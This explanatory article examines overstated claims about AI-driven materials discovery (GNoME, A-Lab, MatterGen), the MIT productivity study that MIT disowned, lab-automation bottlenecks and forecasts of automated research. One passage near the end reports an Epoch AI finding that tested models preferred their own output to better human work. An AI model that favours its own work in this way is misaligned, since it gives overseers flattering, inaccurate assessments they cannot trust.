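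Novelty is a hard criterion to apply. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves, in their abstract, count new compositions within known structure types as new compounds. GdPt₂Ge, one of the three new compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, has the same structure type as YPd₂Si. A known analogue therefore doesn't disqualify a prediction by itself. The case against a prediction is much stronger when its elements would also mix at random, because it may then be just another composition in a known series.

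The predictions most likely to work are also often the least novel, because they are closest to known compounds. Cheetham told 404 Media that most of the entries they had examined might be credible but were "simple derivatives" of known things. The disorder estimates suggest that this was generous, because most of the predicted crystals are probably not credible, even if many of their compositions are.

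DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper. It said that independent scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that GNoME was designed to reuse known structures with different elements. This response answers the complaint about analogues but not the one about ordering.

A long list of predicted crystals can be useful because researchers can screen it by computer. Merchant and colleagues found about 52,000 layered compounds, compared with about 1,000 found earlier by the same method, and 528 possible lithium-ion conductors for batteries, 25 times as many as an earlier study. Cheetham and Seshadri were unimpressed by the lithium conductors mentioned in the paper, because these contain elements such as tellurium and iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down in a working battery. Jakob and colleagues still call such databases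 invaluable, partly because the ordered version of a disordered material gives a rough estimate of its properties. GNoME's calculations also serve as training data for models that simulate how atoms move, which doesn't require anyone to make the crystals.

Screening for disorder may make such lists more useful. Of the 34 compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make, 11 had a low predicted chance of disorder, lay below the hull and passed a check for spontaneous distortion. Eight of these formed, though three were already known and two did not have the predicted structure. None of the other 23 formed. The team identified this combination of filters from the same 34 results, so it needs to be tested on new compounds.

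Palgrave criticized GNoME more harshly than Cheetham and Seshadri did, but had published less about it. Palgrave told 404 Media that many of GNoME's predictions were "clearly nonsensical" and that "basic quality control has not happened", and gave H₂O₁₁ as an example that most high-school students would reject. This example shows that the list contained absurd entries, but not how many. The re-analysis by Palgrave and Schoop's group covered A-Lab's products, not GNoME's list, and Palgrave pointed to Cheetham and Seshadri's work for other faulty entries.

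### From "predicted" to "discovered"

The GNoME paper used the word "discovery" before any press office or journalist did. Its abstract reported "the discovery of 2.2 million structures below the current convex hull" and a tenfold expansion in "stable materials known to humanity". The phrase "below the current convex hull" does qualify the claim, but only a specialist would recognise that. The paper's conclusion also listed unsolved problems, including the entropy of disorder and whether anyone could make the crystals.

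Merchant and Cubuk (2023), two of the paper's authors, titled DeepMind's announcement *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, though in the text they called the 380,000 most stable crystals "promising candidates for experimental synthesis". They did not mention the problem of disorder, and they wrote that the 736 independent matches demonstrated that the predictions "accurately reflect reality".

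Google DeepMind's announcement equated the 2.2 million crystals with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge but did not explain the figure. It also said that computational methods had found 28,000 new materials over the previous decade. At that rate, 2,800 a year, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years. If the 800 years came from this calculation, the comparison is with earlier computer predictions, not with laboratory work. The 28,000 were also crystals on the hull. GNoME predicted 381,000 of those, which would take about 136 years at the same rate.

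A-Lab's claim of novelty also began in its paper, and the announcements left out the paper's hedges. Berkeley Lab reported "41 new compounds" and "more than two new materials per day". It did not mention the limits of the A-Lab team's novelty checks or the six targets with earlier reports. Kristin Persson, who directs the Materials Project, cautioned in the release that "making a material is not for the faint of heart", but she was referring to the long process of developing a commercial product. DeepMind's announcement raised the count to "more than 41 new materials".

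News outlets varied in how clearly they said that the crystals were predictions. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) kept this essential caveat by writing of "hypothetical materials". Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI to predict then make* said that an algorithm had "discovered" more than 2 million structures. The Next Web's *DeepMind's AI has found more new materials in a year than scientists* (2023) used "predict" in its text but claimed 45 times as many materials as in "the entire history of science". That ratio matches a comparison with the 48,000 crystals that earlier calculations had found stable, but the ICSD alone has about 200,000 entries.

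Silicon Republic's *DeepMind discovers millions of potential materials using AI* (2023) made a clearer mistake by reporting that DeepMind claimed researchers had used the model to create 736 new materials. DeepMind had said that outside teams made them independently.

In August 2026, seven months after *Nature* corrected the A-Lab paper, DeepMind's announcement still credited the robotic laboratory with "more than 41 new materials" and had no note of the correction. Berkeley Lab's release still had its original wording in September 2025, but that was before the correction.

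### MatterGen and TaCr₂O₆

The problem with disorder came up again in January 2025, when Microsoft published MatterGen in *Nature*. Its designers knew about the problem, and Microsoft's announcement had a section on compositional disorder. They still presented the disordered TaCr₂O₆ as a novel compound, and The Decoder reported it as a "new material".

Juelsholt, a chemist at Humboldt University of Berlin, challenged this in a talk in November 2025 and in a paper the following April. The sample has the same structure as the form known since 1971, Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂. The two structures look different but coincide when one is rotated by 90 degrees. The older compound was in the reference collection that Microsoft used to check for novelty.

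Juelsholt also refitted Microsoft's diffraction data. In the original model, the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions of the metals. With realistic vibrations, the refit gave a composition of Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, about midway between the intended compound and the known one, and matched the data better, with a χ² of 1.5 instead of 3.6. Juelsholt cautions that this composition could also be wrong, because Microsoft did not describe its instrument in enough detail.

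The title of Juelsholt's paper goes a little too far in saying that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset". The training data contained ordered versions of TaCrO₄, which has equal amounts of the two metals, but nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆. It was a new composition in a known series, though not an obviously useful one. Microsoft had wanted a material that is hard to compress and measured a stiffness of 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound.

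Juelsholt did not contact Microsoft's team before publishing, and no public reply from the team is known. The paper credits the team with releasing its data and code, which made the refit possible.

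## The MIT productivity study and forecasts of automated research

Unlike Juelsholt, readers of the best-known study of AI in materials research had no data to check. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT, released the paper in November 2024. It addressed whether AI makes working materials scientists more productive, which GNoME and A-Lab had left open. MIT disowned the paper six months later.

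### What the study reported

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. An AI tool proposed recipes for compounds with chosen properties, and the scientists decided which to make and test. The company supposedly introduced the tool to randomly assigned teams in three waves, starting in May 2022. Economists value this design because the teams still waiting serve as a comparison group.

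Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patent applications and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. Output rose by 81 percent among the top tenth of scientists and hardly at all among the bottom third. Toner-Rodgers attributed the difference to judgement: the tool automated 57 percent of the work of generating ideas, so scientists spent more time assessing its suggestions, and the best could tell which were worth testing.

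Two prominent MIT economists, David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, supported the work. Dugan and Lahart report in their Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, that the paper came up in congressional testimony the month it was released and that *Nature* highlighted it weeks later.

### Palgrave's doubts and MIT's statement

Palgrave posted a thread about the paper on 12 November 2024. He praised the work but questioned how the study had identified new materials and whether they were useful. He did not allege fabrication.

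The first doubt resembles his objection to A-Lab, since a count of discoveries means little without a sound test of novelty. Toner-Rodgers measured novelty by comparing the atomic structures of the new materials with those of existing compounds. That requires a reliable structure for every material, which A-Lab's software had failed to provide. The paper offered patent filings and prototypes as evidence of usefulness, but that evidence depended on the same data being reliable.

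Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, challenged the study's integrity. He thought the tool sounded too good for 2022 and wondered why a company with such valuable software would keep quiet about it. He wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025, and they took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the veracity of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that the author was no longer at the university. It did not publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy laws.

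Dugan and Lahart report that Toner-Rodgers gave fellow students a different account. He said that he had real data from a company and had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company tried to pull out. But Corning and 3M, the only American materials companies that Elkan thought employed enough scientists for the experiment, both denied running it or sharing data with him. The journalists also compared drafts from April and September 2024 and found that the number of teams had fallen from 421 to 221.

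Critics of A-Lab could re-analyse its products because the diffraction patterns existed. Nobody has publicly confirmed that any data from the MIT experiment exist, so its figures can't support even a more modest estimate of AI's effect.

### What the forecasts lose

Acemoglu and Autor said in MIT's statement that they were going public because the paper was already affecting projections of what AI would do for science. Some official documents had used the paper, though none relied on it heavily.

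The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) summarised three experiments for members of Congress. Toner-Rodgers's was the only one in which already productive workers gained most. In an update dated 16 May, the Service removed that study and added a note quoting MIT. The other two studies, of software developers and customer support agents, remain, and both found larger gains for less experienced workers. The document therefore no longer includes evidence that AI can also widen the gap between workers.

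Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, had made that point more broadly in *The transformative power of AI* (2025), where she cited three studies to argue that high performers benefit most from AI in complex work. Without Toner-Rodgers, she still has studies of entrepreneurs and investors to support this argument, but none of scientific research. Her estimates of AI's effect on European productivity came from other sources.

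GNoME and A-Lab seem to have shaped an example given to the US president's science advisers. The mathematician Terence Tao told a public meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in April 2024 that AI had predicted millions of new, stable materials that "can be automatically synthesized in a laboratory", according to the council's minutes (PCAST, 2024). The two projects support little of this, because most of GNoME's 2.2 million structures did not stay on the convex hull, and A-Lab had attempted only 58 compounds, chosen from a different database.

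The council's policy advice is much less open to criticism. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) recommended shared computing resources, secure access to federal data and responsible use of AI throughout research. It also warned that without proper validation, AI can produce unreliable results that harm a scientific field. If anything, the A-Lab dispute supports that warning.

Other proposals depend even less on the cases. Yang's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* links to Berkeley Lab's description of A-Lab from April 2023, seven months before the disputed count. A Mercatus Center report argues that laboratories must be able to run more experiments because AI produces ideas faster than scientists can test them. That would be true even if many of the ideas were bad, since someone would still have to test them to find out which ones were.

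Forecasts of economic growth are more abstract. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes earlier theoretical work in which automating production raises growth once, whereas automating enough research could make growth accelerate without limit. The paper predates all three cases, so their problems don't directly affect it. But Toner-Rodgers had claimed to provide the first causal evidence of AI's effect on research in a real company, and economists can no longer use that evidence to test such models.

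Forecasts about AI research itself draw on different evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, cites AI companies' growing use of their own models. It finds no consensus on whether progress will accelerate or level off, and warns that new data may not settle the question because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### If people still do the analysis

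Leeman and colleagues closed their critique of A-Lab by arguing that if human analysis is the slowest step, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one. The Toner-Rodgers study would have been useful evidence for this argument because it claimed that human judgement determined who gained from AI. But the study has been discredited, so the argument has to rest on its reasoning alone.

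A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows how this works when one step follows another. If p is the share of the time that a laboratory automates and k is how many times faster that share becomes, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose, for illustration, that analysis takes 40 percent of the time spent on each sample and stays manual, so p = 0.6. If robots do everything else ten times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2 times as fast. If they do it a hundred times as fast, the overall speedup is still only about 2.5, and it cannot exceed 1/0.4 = 2.5 however fast the robots are. Better software that halved the analysts' time would help more, giving a speedup of 1/(0.2 + 0.06), or about 3.8, with robots only ten times as fast.

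In this example the laboratory does get faster. Leeman and colleagues' stronger claim, that there is no gain at all, applies when the laboratory makes and analyses samples at the same time and its analysts are already fully occupied. If the analysts can handle ten samples a week and chemists already make ten, robots that make a hundred will only create a backlog.

A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. Palgrave, Schoop and their five co-authors posted their re-analysis of 43 products about two months after the paper appeared. They lacked the raw data and had other duties, so those two months are a poor measure of how fast experts can work. Still, a few specialists could not have checked A-Lab's output that closely as fast as the lab produced it.

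The formula treats the manual share as fixed, although software may learn to do the analysis. It also assumes that the laboratory needs as many experiments as before. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) say in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* that autonomous laboratories must get more information from each experiment and turn data into knowledge more efficiently, as well as run more experiments in a given time. If software chose experiments well enough to halve the number needed, the analysts would have half as much to do.

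### Checking a proof and checking that it is new

In mathematics, computers can already do much of the checking. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

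The correction to the A-Lab paper took more than two years. That contrast somewhat overstates the difference in checking speed, because Palgrave also raised his objections within a day. But his thread could not settle the dispute, because people can disagree about what a powder pattern shows is in the powder. With a formal proof, a computer can verify that each line follows from the ones before, so people need to confirm only that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

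Lean does not check whether anyone has proved the theorem before, so a new proof of Pythagoras' theorem would also pass. This hardly mattered for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had followed the problem closely for more than 160 years and would have known of an earlier proof, but they follow most open problems far less closely.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, objected that a problem was listed as "open" on the site only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, and Weil deleted the post.

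A-Lab's team had put similar trust in the Materials Project's label "theoretical". Proof checking would not have prevented the Erdős error, because it tests whether a solution is correct, not whether it is new. Still, GPT-5 had been useful in finding papers that an expert had missed. A similar search might have shown A-Lab's team earlier reports that gave a target's composition in a different form.

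### Palgrave's forecast, field by field

In January 2024 Palgrave expected AI to take longer to change more technical fields. According to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*, he acknowledged that AI had made "big advances" but thought people were too inclined to feel that it had to change everything "right now".

The forecast has failed in mathematics, which is as technical as any subject. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the field's most famous conjectures less than three years after the forecast.

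Weather forecasting has also changed quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Aardvark Weather, which in 2025 replaced the whole traditional sequence of numerical prediction with a single machine-learning system. Several AI weather models are now in operational use. Forecasters can train models on decades of measurements and compare each prediction with the actual weather within days. AI agents did much worse on a test of questions about Earth observation, a related task. They answered only 33 percent correctly, and their code failed 58 percent of the time.

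The evidence from AI research is mixed. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Choosing experiments takes judgement, so this is evidence that AI can speed up more than the routine parts of research.

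In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six models on tasks from its own research. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference would be a serious weakness in a system that had to judge its own discoveries. The two studies are compatible because a model can be very good at choosing the next experiment and still be poor at judging the significance of the finished work.

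Palgrave's forecast has held up best in his own field, although autonomous laboratories are spreading. The University of Toronto alone has 50, according to the Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026). The consortium reports that its research has identified top-performing catalysts for making hydrogen and discovered new lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty particles that carry drugs into the body. A company that grew out of it finds cooling fluids for data centres about 100 times faster than conventional methods do. If that figure covers only the search, the bottleneck formula implies a much smaller gain in bringing a fluid to market.

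Other groups are still building their systems. *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development* describes a platform, presented by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in September 2026, that will test thousands of variants of thin-film materials for solar cells and similar devices. Attwood (2026) reported another new laboratory in November in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) announced software agents that run complex materials simulations from start to finish. These agents speed up prediction but not laboratory work. People are still on call to fix the robots, as reflected in the title of Sisson's (2026) article, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

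Much of this work aims for better performance, which is easier to verify than a new crystal structure. A catalyst that produces more hydrogen is useful whether or not its atoms are ordered as predicted. Lee and colleagues judge that the first generation of autonomous laboratories is still limited, with each system confined to a narrow kind of experiment. A-Lab attempted the harder task of recognising unfamiliar compounds, and its makers still had to check the results by hand for the 2026 correction.
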